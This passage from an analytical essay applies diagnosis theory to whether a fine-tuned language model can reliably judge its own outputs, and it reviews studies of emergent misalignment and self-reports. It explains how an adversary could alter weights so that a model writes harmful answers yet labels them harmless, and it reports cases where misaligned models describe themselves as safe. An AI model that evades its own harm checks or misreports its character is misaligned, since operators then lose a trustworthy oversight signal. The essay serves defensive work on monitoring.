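|---|---|
| None | 80.9% |
| B only | 9.0% |
| C only | 9.0% |
| B and C | 1.0% |
| A only | 0.08% |
| A and at least one other | 0.02% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, the system has to handle only the first four cases, and A is fault-free in all of them. A's tests of B and C are therefore enough for a correct diagnosis, even when both are faulty. If the limit were instead on the number of faults, three units could handle only one. An observer who allowed for one fault would then blame A if B and C passed each other and both failed A. Given the failure rates, however, it is about 12 times as likely that B and C are both faulty as that A alone is.

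A weighted form of the majority requirement still holds. Each unit gets the weight log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), which is larger for more reliable units. With natural logarithms, A weighs 6.9 and B and C weigh 2.2 each. A set of faulty units is above the threshold exactly when its total weight is below a limit, which is 6.7 here. With enough tests, diagnosis is possible unless the units can be split into two groups that each weigh less than the limit. This is the earlier argument about two equal groups, with total weight replacing the number of units. No such split exists here because A alone weighs more than the limit.

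When A fails, which happens once in 1,000 cases, this scheme may give a wrong diagnosis with no sign of the error. The scheme also depends on accurate failure rates. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems*, Lee and Shin call obtaining such probabilities for real computers "an important unsolved problem".

Weights can also be combined with the Barsi rule, which makes it easier to calculate how much a weighted system can diagnose. Raghavan (1996) showed that the time this takes grows at most with the square of the number of tests. Under the arbitrary-result rule, the same problem is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

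### When honest testers make mistakes

In the models so far, a fault-free tester is always right, but real tests are less reliable. Lee and Shin define a test's fault coverage as the probability that it detects a fault when there is one. A test may miss a fault because it never exercises the broken part of the unit, or because the fault is intermittent and absent during the test. Lee and Shin cite studies of real systems in which over 80% of faults were either intermittent or transient, meaning that an outside disturbance caused them and they then passed.

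Imperfect coverage is especially damaging to the Barsi rule, because a single mistaken 0 clears a faulty unit. Suppose that 10 of 12 units are faulty, and that the two honest testers each have 90% coverage and miss faults independently. Even if the faulty testers follow the rule perfectly, each faulty unit has a 19% chance of receiving a 0 from at least one honest tester. The observer then has only about a 12% chance of catching all 10.

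One remedy is to repeat the test. In Nikolova's method, the units run the whole set of tests many times until every intermittent fault has appeared at least once. The system can then handle as many intermittent faults as permanent ones, although the diagnosis may be incomplete if some faults have not yet appeared.

Repeating a test helps only if each run has a new chance of detecting the fault. The table shows how often a faulty unit passes every test in each of three cases. In all three, the first test detects 90% of faults. In the middle case, the test can never detect 5% of faults, and whether it misses any other fault is independent from one run to the next.

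| Number of tests | All misses independent | 5% of faults out of reach | Same faults missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

After two or three tests, nearly all the remaining misses in the middle case are faults that the test can't detect, so repeating it would help very little. Asking different testers has the same limitation if they all use the same test. A different kind of test could help if it detects faults that the first one misses.

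Repeating a test on a unit also increases false alarms if one failure is enough to declare it faulty. If each test fails a working unit 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in five independent tests is 9.6%. Requiring at least three failures out of five reduces this to about 0.008%, and five tests with 90% coverage each still miss only 0.9% of faults. Lee and Shin describe several methods that count failures against a threshold. One by Fussell and Rangarajan works even in a ring, where each unit has few neighbours, by having the same pairs of units compare their results many times.

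All the methods in Lee and Shin's survey that allow for imperfect tests assume that different testers' results are statistically independent. Lee and Shin call this a serious limitation. They add that most of the methods tolerate arbitrary behaviour from faulty testers, so dependence among those testers' results may lower accuracy without making the methods useless. This argument does not cover honest testers that miss the same faults.

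### Are the faults random or chosen?

The case for the Barsi rule is that two random faults are unlikely to hide each other. But a saboteur can hide two altered units by making them pass each other, which is the one result the rule excludes. With four units, the observer may again see two pairs whose members pass each other and fail the other pair. These results contradict the rule, so the observer can tell that something is wrong, but not which pair was sabotaged.

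Sabotage makes the other probabilities unreliable too. A saboteur has good reason to choose unit A, the one whose tests the observer trusts most, so its past failure rate of one in 1,000 is no longer evidence of whether it is working. Coverage also stops predicting whether a test will catch the fault. If a test misses 5% of random faults, a saboteur who knows the test can choose one of those faults, and the test will miss it every time.

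Barborak and colleagues describe how researchers handle faulty units in a related problem, reaching agreement among computers. In the worst case, the researchers assume that the faulty units coordinate using the complete state of the system. This is the safest assumption, but defending against such units takes the most resources. The assumption also needs a limit on how many units the adversary controls, since otherwise the adversary could make them all fail at once. The arbitrary-result rule offers the same protection in diagnosis, with t as the limit. Friedman's lists of suspects remain valid under this rule because they never relied on faulty testers reporting correctly.

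The choice of rule therefore depends on where the faults come from. For wear and manufacturing defects, the Barsi rule is often reasonable, and t + 2 units may be enough. If someone may have chosen the faults to hide them, a faulty tester's verdict is worth nothing, including its verdict on itself, and the requirement goes back to 2t + 1 units.

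## When can self-classification by a fine-tuned model be sound?

Preparata and colleagues wrote their theorems for processors and chips. Nobody seems to have published an application to language models, so the one below has no source to cite. The theorems are proven, but only argument supports extending them from circuits to weights, so anyone who rejects the choice of unit below can also reject the results that depend on it.

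Diagnosis theory also doesn't map exactly onto self-classification. A test in diagnosis theory checks whether a unit is faulty, while self-classification checks whether an output is harmful. We can connect the two by calling a model faulty if an adversary has altered it to write harmful outputs. When the model judges one of those outputs, a verdict of "harmful" corresponds to a test result of 1, and "harmless" to 0. But a user can also trick an intact model into writing a harmful answer, and if the model then correctly flags it, that verdict doesn't mean the model is faulty.

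### What counts as one unit

For a language model, a unit might be a running copy, a conversation or a file of weights. The right choice depends on how faults arise. In *(t, k)-Diagnosable System*, Araki and Shibata describe the standard model as one that splits a system into n independent units. The limit t on the number of faulty units means little if one unit can't fail without the others. So the unit here is a set of weights that a single alteration can change.

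Copies of the same model count as one unit in Theorem 1. Suppose an operator downloads a model, runs five copies of it and has each copy judge the outputs of the others. If an adversary altered the file before the download, all five copies are faulty, and otherwise none of them is. The operator therefore can't set n to 5 and rely on the theorem's allowance for two faulty units. Five conversations with a single copy, or five differently worded judging prompts, also count as one unit.

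The unit also depends on who the adversary is. A company might host one base model and attach a separate low-rank adapter for each customer. A data-only adversary who buys fine-tuning from this company changes one adapter, so the base model without the adapter is a second unit. If a write-access adversary merges an adapter into the weights and passes on the resulting file, the recipient has only one unit.

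A model may use mostly different weights to write harmful answers and to judge them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that matter most for each of four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing to write them, explaining why a request is harmful, and recognising that it is. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Writing and judging might therefore count as two units when damage is accidental, since an accident may well spare one of them. But they count as a single unit against an adversary who can write to the model's file, because both sets of weights are in that file and the adversary can alter them at once.

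### What the theorems give for a model that judges itself

Theorem 1 requires n to be at least 2t + 1, so with one unit (n = 1), t must be 0. The guarantee that the observer can identify every faulty unit therefore holds only when nobody has altered the model and there is no fault to find.

Under the criterion in Liu and colleagues, a self-test can't separate two fault sets, so an operator with several different models gains nothing by having each one judge its own outputs as well as those of the others. The standard model assumes that no unit tests itself, as Araki and Shibata note, but allowing self-tests would not change which fault sets can be separated.

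Self-tests therefore never raise t, however many units the system has. If two fault sets can produce the same syndrome, they can still do so when every unit also tests itself and reports 0, because a fault-free unit must report 0 on itself and a faulty one may. In the ring of five units, for example, the results 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 left it open whether unit 1 was faulty alone or together with unit 2, and adding five self-tests that all return 0 doesn't settle the question.

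The outcome is very different if a faulty tester always reports a faulty unit as faulty, which is the rule in *A theory of diagnosability of digital systems*. For this rule, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Local Diagnosis Algorithm for Hypercube-like Networks under the BGM Diagnosis Model* that a test can also separate two fault sets, F₁ and F₂, when the tester and the tested unit are both in one set and neither is in the other. Their theorem is about two distinct units, but it extends easily to self-tests. Suppose a unit is in F₁ and not in F₂. If F₁ is the faulty set, the unit is faulty and the rule forces its self-test to be 1. If F₂ is the faulty set, the unit is fault-free and its self-test is 0, so the result shows which set is faulty.

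With this extension, a single unit can diagnose itself, and a larger system can find all its faults even when every unit is faulty. Without self-tests, the Barsi rule needs t + 2 units. An improvement this large is suspect because the extended rule assumes that an altered model always flags its own harmful outputs, which is what the operator wanted to find out.

In hardware, the rule is plausible because the tests are long, but self-classification has little of this protection. The model reads one output and replies with one word, and it has no stored list of correct responses to compare the output with. The same weights that wrote the harmful text also decide whether to flag it, so asking several times adds no independent check. Self-classification is therefore sound only if the alteration left the model's judgement intact, and no combination of self-tests can establish that.

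### A definition of soundness

Let A be the set of altered weights that the adversary is able to produce, and let ε be the miss rate that the operator is willing to tolerate, such as 1%. Self-classification is sound if, for every set of weights W in A,

P(verdict "harmless" | output harmful, weights W) ≤ ε.

The probability is an average over the harmful outputs that the altered model writes in use. But the condition must hold for every alteration, not just on average across them, because an adversary who can choose among alterations will choose one that produces bad verdicts.

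A model that answers "harmful" to everything meets this definition, so the operator also needs a limit on false alarms. Because the definition averages over outputs, an altered model might miss every harmful output on one rare subject and still keep its overall miss rate below 1%. Operators worried about a particular subject, such as weapons, would have to apply the condition to harmful outputs on that subject alone.

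If A contains all possible weights, self-classification is not sound. An altered model could write harmful answers for users and reply "harmless" to every judging prompt. Its miss rate would be 100%, which exceeds any ε below 1. Such weights plausibly exist, because chat models already respond differently to different kinds of prompt, and always giving the same reply to one kind is about the simplest behaviour a model can have and requires no ability to judge. A more capable model would be no safer in this respect, since it is at least as able to treat users' prompts and judging prompts differently.

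Self-classification can therefore be sound only if something keeps such weights out of A. Nothing keeps them out when the adversary has write access. For a data-only adversary, A contains whatever the company's training procedure can produce from a file that passes inspection. This set is smaller, but nobody can list what is in it, so its effect on soundness has to be determined by experiment. A might also be small enough if the change is an accident, if the adversary does not know about the check, or if corrupting the judge would damage the model so badly that the recipient would notice.

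### If the change is an accident

Many people make models less safe by fine-tuning them, without intending to. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, investigated what happens inside a model when this occurs. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics, to produce 138 altered versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to write a plan after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions.

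A model might comply more because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it distinguishes them and complies anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the altered ones. At the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The lowest score was 0.9987, where guessing gives 0.5. *DataShield* (2026) used a similar method and also found that fine-tuned models still separated the two kinds of request internally and had simply become more compliant.

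This is encouraging for self-classification, since a model that had lost the distinction could not judge at all. But it does not show that the verdicts are right. As Cao and colleagues point out, a probe shows what information a model's activations contain, and the model may not use it. Their results were also worse at the last point before the answer begins, where the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. A verdict is also an answer, and the model starts to compute it at the same point, just after the judging prompt. Nobody asked these 138 models for verdicts, so it is unclear whether their judgement weakened along with their refusals.

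The probes also did worse on requests from collections not used in their training. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the last word of the request. Part of the near-perfect result comes from differences between the collections that supplied the harmful and the harmless requests.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report a much more serious effect. They fine-tuned three guard models, which are built to classify harmful text, on 2,000 harmless instructions each. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero, but it didn't comply with them either. All its replies were off-topic or incoherent. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, although harmful and harmless prompts remained about as far apart in its activations as before. Cao and colleagues warn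 about this situation, in which a model has the information but doesn't use it.

The test used only 20 harmful prompts, and Hossain and colleagues scored the replies by searching for refusal keywords, an odd way to measure a classifier, whose job is to give a label. An intact WildGuard "refused" only seven of the 20 prompts, which suggests that the method missed many correct classifications. Still, the collapse of Granite Guardian is too large for scoring alone to explain. A simple remedy is for the operator's software to block an output whenever the verdict is unreadable.

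Accidents are manageable because nobody is trying to hide them. The operator can give the fine-tuned model a fresh set of examples with known labels and count its errors. If it judges 300 harmful outputs and misses none, the operator can be 95% confident that the true miss rate on similar outputs is below 1%. This result applies only to the alteration tested, not to every alteration in A, so the operator has to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning. The labels also have to come from a source other than the model being tested. The test shows much less when an adversary has altered the weights, because the alteration can leave the model accurate on everything the operator thinks to test.

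### If the adversary does not know about the check

An adversary who wants harmful outputs and hasn't thought about self-classification has no reason to interfere with the model's judgement, so fine-tuning may leave that judgement intact. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) provides some support for this, although it studies self-reports rather than verdicts on single outputs.

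Orgad and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They weakened refusals in two models, each in two ways, a narrow one and a broad one that altered many more weights. They then asked the models whether requests were harmful. Both methods targeted refusal, so any effect on the models' ability to recognize harmful requests was a side effect. The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which they targeted that ability instead.

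| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Flags harmful requests | Flags harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals weakened (narrow) | 6% | 99% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals weakened (broad) | 11% | 99% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, intact | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals weakened (narrow) | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals weakened (broad) | 19% | 18% | 12% |
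| Qwen2.5-14B, recognition disabled | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The altered Llama models flagged 99% of harmful requests, as high a share as before. But they also flagged a large share of harmless requests, so few operators would use them for long.

Self-classification was unsound in the Qwen models. After the broad alteration, the model went along with most harmful requests and classified 82% of them as harmless. Its explanations also became strange. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, it replied that the term "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. For a request about building a network of hijacked computers, it mentioned the high cost.

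These two models judged requests rather than their own answers, and two is a small sample. But soundness is a claim about every alteration in A, so one failure refutes it, and an adversary can cause that failure without knowing that the check exists.

An adversary's ignorance of self-classification is also a poor safeguard. Asking a model whether its own text is harmful is an obvious idea, and researchers have published versions of it since 2023. The operator cannot confirm that an unknown adversary hasn't thought of it.

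### If corrupting the judge damages the model

If a model that lost its judgement always became worse at everything else too, an operator could reject any model that performed badly on ordinary tests. Self-classification would then be sound for the remaining models.

Orgad and colleagues tried to disable the recognition of harm without affecting other abilities, but they couldn't do it with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy on trivia questions and the coherence of its text declined along with its recognition of harm, and all three collapsed under stronger interventions. They concluded that this model's recognition of harm is deeply entangled with its basic use of language.

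The attempt succeeded with Qwen2.5-14B. The altered model classified 99% of harmful requests as harmless, yet it answered 66% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 69% before. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, it scored 4.5 out of 5, against 5.0 for the original, so it still had knowledge that its verdicts no longer reflected. The model was not dangerous in itself, since it still refused 81% of harmful requests, but the experiment shows that a model can stop classifying harmful requests correctly while keeping most of its other abilities.

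The model's average score on a group of reasoning and reading tests fell from 66% to 51% as a side effect. A recipient who ran those tests and knew the original score would have noticed the drop, but someone who just tried the model out might not have.

The Llama result shows only that one method failed on one model. It is not a guarantee, because an adversary can try other methods and choose a model on which they work. Fine-tuning may also do less damage to a model's general abilities than the method in this experiment. The models that Martin and Roger trained to detect cyberattacks began to answer an unrelated judging question wrongly, while their scores on general tests hardly moved. If fine-tuning can disturb verdicts that much by accident while barely changing those scores, an operator can't count on general tests to reveal deliberate corruption.

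### Is an alarm worth more than silence?

Diagnosis theory shows why a verdict of "harmful" is more credible than one of "harmless". In a self-test, a faulty tester is always testing a faulty unit, so the nine rules for faulty testers that Nikolova compared reduce to three. Under all of them, a fault-free unit reports 0 on itself, so only a faulty unit can report 1.

| What a faulty unit reports on itself | Meaning of a 0 | Meaning of a 1 |
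|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Fault-free | Faulty |
| 0 or 1 | Could be either | Faulty |
| Always 0 | Could be either | Never occurs |

A 1 proves that the unit is faulty. A 0 is informative only under the first rule, the extended Barsi rule. This is consistent with the earlier result that self-tests never raise t, because that result is about the worst case, in which the faulty unit reports 0.

An adversary who wants harmful outputs to pass the check has good reason to stop the model from flagging them and no obvious reason to make it flag them. So if an altered model flags its own harmful output, the adversary probably either failed to corrupt the model's judgment or never tried.

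Real models raise false alarms, so a flag is evidence, not proof. Its strength depends on the false-positive rate, which an alteration can change. The intact Llama model flagged 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, so a harmful request was about 50 times as likely to be flagged. After the broad alteration, the figures were 99% and 63%, so a harmful request was only 1.6 times as likely to be flagged, and a flag was very weak evidence about an individual request. The increase in flags was still a sign of trouble, because an operator who expects 2% of harmless requests to be flagged and sees 63% knows that something has happened to the model.

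### A worked example

The reliability of a verdict also depends on how often alterations corrupt the model's judgment. Suppose a company hosts 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 1,000 (1%) write harmful outputs. It asks each model to judge one of its own typical outputs, which is harmful for those 1,000 models and harmless for the other 99,000. A harmful model detects its harmful output 99.2% of the time if its judgment is intact, the rate DeepSeek-V3.2 reached on other models' responses, and never if its judgment is corrupted. The harmless models wrongly flag their outputs 1% of the time, which gives 990 false alarms and 98,010 correct passes.

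The unknown is c, the share of harmful fine-tunes that corrupt the judge. If c is 50%, 500 harmful models pass because their judges are corrupt. The other 500 have working judges, which catch 496 and miss four. Altogether, 504 harmful models pass, alongside 98,010 harmless ones, so the chance that a model with a "harmless" verdict is harmful is 504 in 98,514, or about 0.5%.

| Harmful fine-tunes that corrupt the judge (c) | Harmful models passed | Harmful models flagged | Chance of harm after "harmless" | Chance of harm after "harmful" |
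|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 992 | 0.008% | 50% |
| 50% | 504 | 496 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0% | 0% |

Without any check, the chance that a given model is harmful is 1%. If no judges are corrupt, a "harmless" verdict reduces this chance by a factor of more than 100. If half are corrupt, the verdict only halves it. If all are corrupt, the check achieves nothing, and the company still has 990 false alarms to investigate.

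Alarms stay informative for longer as c rises, until it reaches about 99%. With half the judges corrupt, a flagged model is still about 33 times as likely to be harmful as a model picked at random. It makes sense for the company to investigate every alarm, but it can't treat a model as safe just because the model raised no alarm.

The company also can't work out c from the verdicts. If all the judges of harmful models are corrupt, it sees 990 alarms, which is close to the 1,000 it would expect if there were no harmful models.

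The chance that a harmful model passes is 0.008 + 0.992c, where c is the chance that its judge is corrupt. The first term comes from mistakes by intact judges and the second from corruption. Once c exceeds about 0.8%, corruption lets through more harmful models than those mistakes do, and making the judge more accurate does little good. If c is 50%, making intact judges perfect would reduce the number of harmful models passed from 504 to 500 in every 1,000. Asking each model for a second verdict might catch the four missed by intact judges, but none of the 500 with corrupt judges.

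## Does a model's account of itself follow its behaviour after harmful fine-tuning?

The company in the worked example can't learn from verdicts how many of its harmful models have corrupt judges. It could instead collect self-reports by asking each model whether it is safe or harmful, what it would do in some situation, or which of two AI systems it resembles. A self-report describes the model's general character, whereas self-classification gives a verdict on one output, so either could be accurate when the other is not. Self-reports are easy to collect and don't require a harmful output. But they help only if an alteration that makes a model harmful also changes how the model describes itself.

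### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes and found that the models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful much more broadly.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1's average fell from 93 to 42. The other three started between 89 and 93 and fell to between 54 and 68. Versions trained on secure code scored between 82 and 96. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge.

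A common explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and later training settles it on one of them, a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on code with hidden security holes would then pull the model towards malicious characters in general, because quietly inserting such holes is more typical of them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this inside four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature by hand could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model back close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

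If a harmful model is in effect playing a villain, it should also describe itself as one.

### Fifteen versions of GPT-4.1

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this in February 2026, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They took three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) and fine-tuned each on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then tried to repair each altered model by fine-tuning it again on correct answers or secure code. This gave 15 versions, including the three base models.

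The researchers measured three things, each on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned):

- **Harm.** Each version responded ten times to 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4.1 rated the responses, and only the worst of the ten counted.
- **Stated intentions.** Each version chose between two courses of action in hypothetical situations, for example when telling the truth would conflict with its objectives.
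- **Self-assessment.** Each version described itself in four ways: by choosing between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", by giving a number from 0 to 10, by rating statements about itself, and indirectly. In the indirect version, the prompt might state that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used.

Across the 15 versions, the rank correlation was 0.90 between stated intentions and harm, and 0.89 between stated intentions and self-assessment. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the versions in the same order. The correlation between harm and self-assessment, which matters most to an operator, was lower, at 0.79. The three base models raise this figure because they score close to zero on both measures. For the 12 fine-tuned versions alone, the published averages give a correlation of about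 0.7.

The exceptions are more worrying than the average. This table shows what happened to the models trained on wrong trivia answers.

| Model | Harm: base | Harm: altered | Harm: after repair | Self-assessment: base | Self-assessment: altered | Self-assessment: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
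| Nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

The repair largely worked on the full model, and its self-assessment fell accordingly. The repair mostly failed on nano, yet nano's self-assessment dropped almost to its level before any tampering. The full model repaired with secure code also rated itself 0.14, but its harm score was only 0.17. An operator who asks a repaired model whether the repair worked could therefore get the same answer from a fairly safe model and a very harmful one.

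The harm score may exaggerate the gap between a repaired model's self-assessment and its behaviour, because it counts only the worst of ten responses. A model could behave well most of the time and still score badly, in which case its self-assessment would be less wrong than it looks. But an operator still has to worry about the worst responses.

The measures also gave different results for insecure code. The full model trained on it had a harm score of 0.41 and rated itself 0.51, but scored only 0.13 on stated intentions. How much a self-report revealed depended on the training data and the question asked.

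### Six training sets and two kinds of self-description

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, looked more closely at the effect of the training data. Using the same settings each time, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets: insecure code, risky financial advice, advice on extreme sports, and bad medical, legal and security advice. All six models became harmful.

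In one task, each model read descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and chose which it resembled more. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of runs. This fits their behaviour, since each gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 87 to 93% of the 350 test questions.

The other three models chose the aligned system every time. Yet by the same measure, the insecure-code model gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%. Two of the most harmful models in the experiment therefore always described themselves as safe. Weckauff and colleagues call the models that identified themselves as harmful "coherent" and the other three "inverted". They don't know which property of the training data determines whether a model becomes coherent or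 inverted.

In a second task, each model was given one of its earlier answers next to an invented alternative and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. The finance, sports and medical models picked their own answer 99%, 93% and 88% of the time when it was highly harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was highly harmful.

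The task seems to measure which kind of text a model associates with itself, so the results don't show that the models could recognise their own writing. Each model chose between its own answer and an alternative, and one was always harmful and the other harmless. A model that always chose the harmless text would pick all of its own harmless answers and none of its harmful ones, which is close to what the insecure-code model did.

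Weckauff and colleagues repeated both tasks with Llama 3.1 70B. The two groups were the same, although the differences were smaller.

| Training data | Qwen chose misaligned system | Llama chose misaligned system | Qwen picked its own highly harmful answers | Llama picked its own highly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
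| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | Under half | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | Under half | 41% |

The inverted models' answers showed some sign of the change. On the self-assessment questions from the February study, the inverted Qwen models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the base model. An operator who had the base model's score could have noticed the rise, but would have missed it by asking only which system the model resembled. A very harmful model can also score close to its base model on such questions, as the repaired nano model did.

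The last task comes closest to self-classification. The models predicted how harmful a judge would rate their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, either before writing them or with the answers in view. All six models rated their harmful answers too low and their harmless answers too high. Seeing the answers made the predictions only slightly more accurate, and the coherent models did no better than the inverted ones. The models made the same errors when rating other models' answers, so bias towards their own answers is an unlikely cause. Weckauff and colleagues point out that guesses clustered in the middle of the scale would also produce this pattern.

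Insecure code also stands out in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked each harmful model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave widely varying answers and often failed to name their real developer, which an operator could easily notice. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly and consistently. A change appeared only when the researchers told it to reply as a piece of Python code, or when they asked it to pick out its own summaries of news articles, which it did about as well as chance.

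Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning breaks up the model's usual character without replacing it with a consistent villain. Costa and Vicente found similar instability when models answered questionnaires while playing assigned characters. They had GPT-4o answer each of 3,000 combinations of character and question ten times. After training on insecure code, the ten ratings differed by at least four points on a six-point scale for 109 combinations, compared with two combinations after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. If self-reports vary this much too, an operator would need to ask many times, and inconsistency among the answers might be a better warning sign than their average.

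### Harm and self-assessment inside the model

Weckauff and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At each layer, the activations for one answer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for harmful and harmless answers separately, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. They found a self-assessment direction the same way, using answers in which the model rated itself as aligned or misaligned.

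In all six models, the harm direction h and the self-assessment direction s (each scaled to length 1) were nearly at right angles. If fine-tuning moves the activations a distance α along h, their position along s changes by α(h · s), where h · s is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At a right angle the cosine is 0, so the position along s doesn't change. With a cosine of 0.05, moving ten units towards harm would move the model only half a unit towards describing itself as misaligned. So fine-tuning can in principle make a model much more harmful and leave its self-assessment nearly unchanged.

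This finding is preliminary. One direction comes from prompts where the models answered test questions and the other from prompts where they described themselves, and this difference could hide a real connection. The directions were also nearly orthogonal in the coherent models, where harm and self-description changed together. The geometry therefore shows how the two could change separately, but not why they did so in only three of the models. The behaviour of the inverted models is stronger evidence that one can change without the other.

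### Introspection or a learned description?

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic requires that an introspective description be accurate and depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must also be unable to infer the answer from its own earlier outputs. Lindsey's experiments suggest that models can sometimes meet such conditions, but not consistently. Without training in self-report, models are also unreliable at reporting what they have learned, according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026).

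The coherent models may just be role-playing. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can call itself misaligned because that character would, even if the model has no access to its own internal states. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out, but they note in favour of something closer to self-knowledge that the self-assessments fell again after realignment. Role-play would explain that too, since realignment also pushes the model back towards the character of a helpful assistant. It would also explain the result of the indirect test, because a model playing a harmful agent would answer in the language assigned to harmful agents.

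The source of an accurate warning matters to an operator because it affects when the warning will fail. A self-report that depends on what the model does should remain accurate after many kinds of alteration. If the report instead comes from a character the model plays, it is accurate only while that character matches the model's behaviour, which it did not in the inverted models.

Models without harmful fine-tuning also seem to know little that is specific to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models from six labs to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, for each of a range of academic subjects. The predictions barely correlated with the measured rates (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but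 it was 0.28 when the same models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves correlated even better with a given model's behaviour, at 0.35.

The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

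These results don't contradict the 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues found. Vaugrante and colleagues compared how harmful different models were overall, whereas Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can identify the situations in which it behaves worse. A model could take on a generally harmful persona and describe itself as harmful, yet still be unable to describe its specific behaviour accurately.

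Models are less accurate when they report smaller changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly uploaded fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests had changed from the base model's, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given area, such as weapons. Without special training, the models were right only 13 to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test, while random guessing would give 33%. This question is harder than asking whether a model is harmful, because a correct answer also requires knowing how the base model behaved, but an operator would want it answered after fine-tuning a model.

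### Nobody trained these models to hide anything

The harmful training sets in these experiments contained bad advice, wrong answers or insecure code. None was designed to deceive a judge or an operator, and the inverted models' false self-reports were a side effect. The experiments therefore show what happens to self-reports when the adversary hasn't thought about them.

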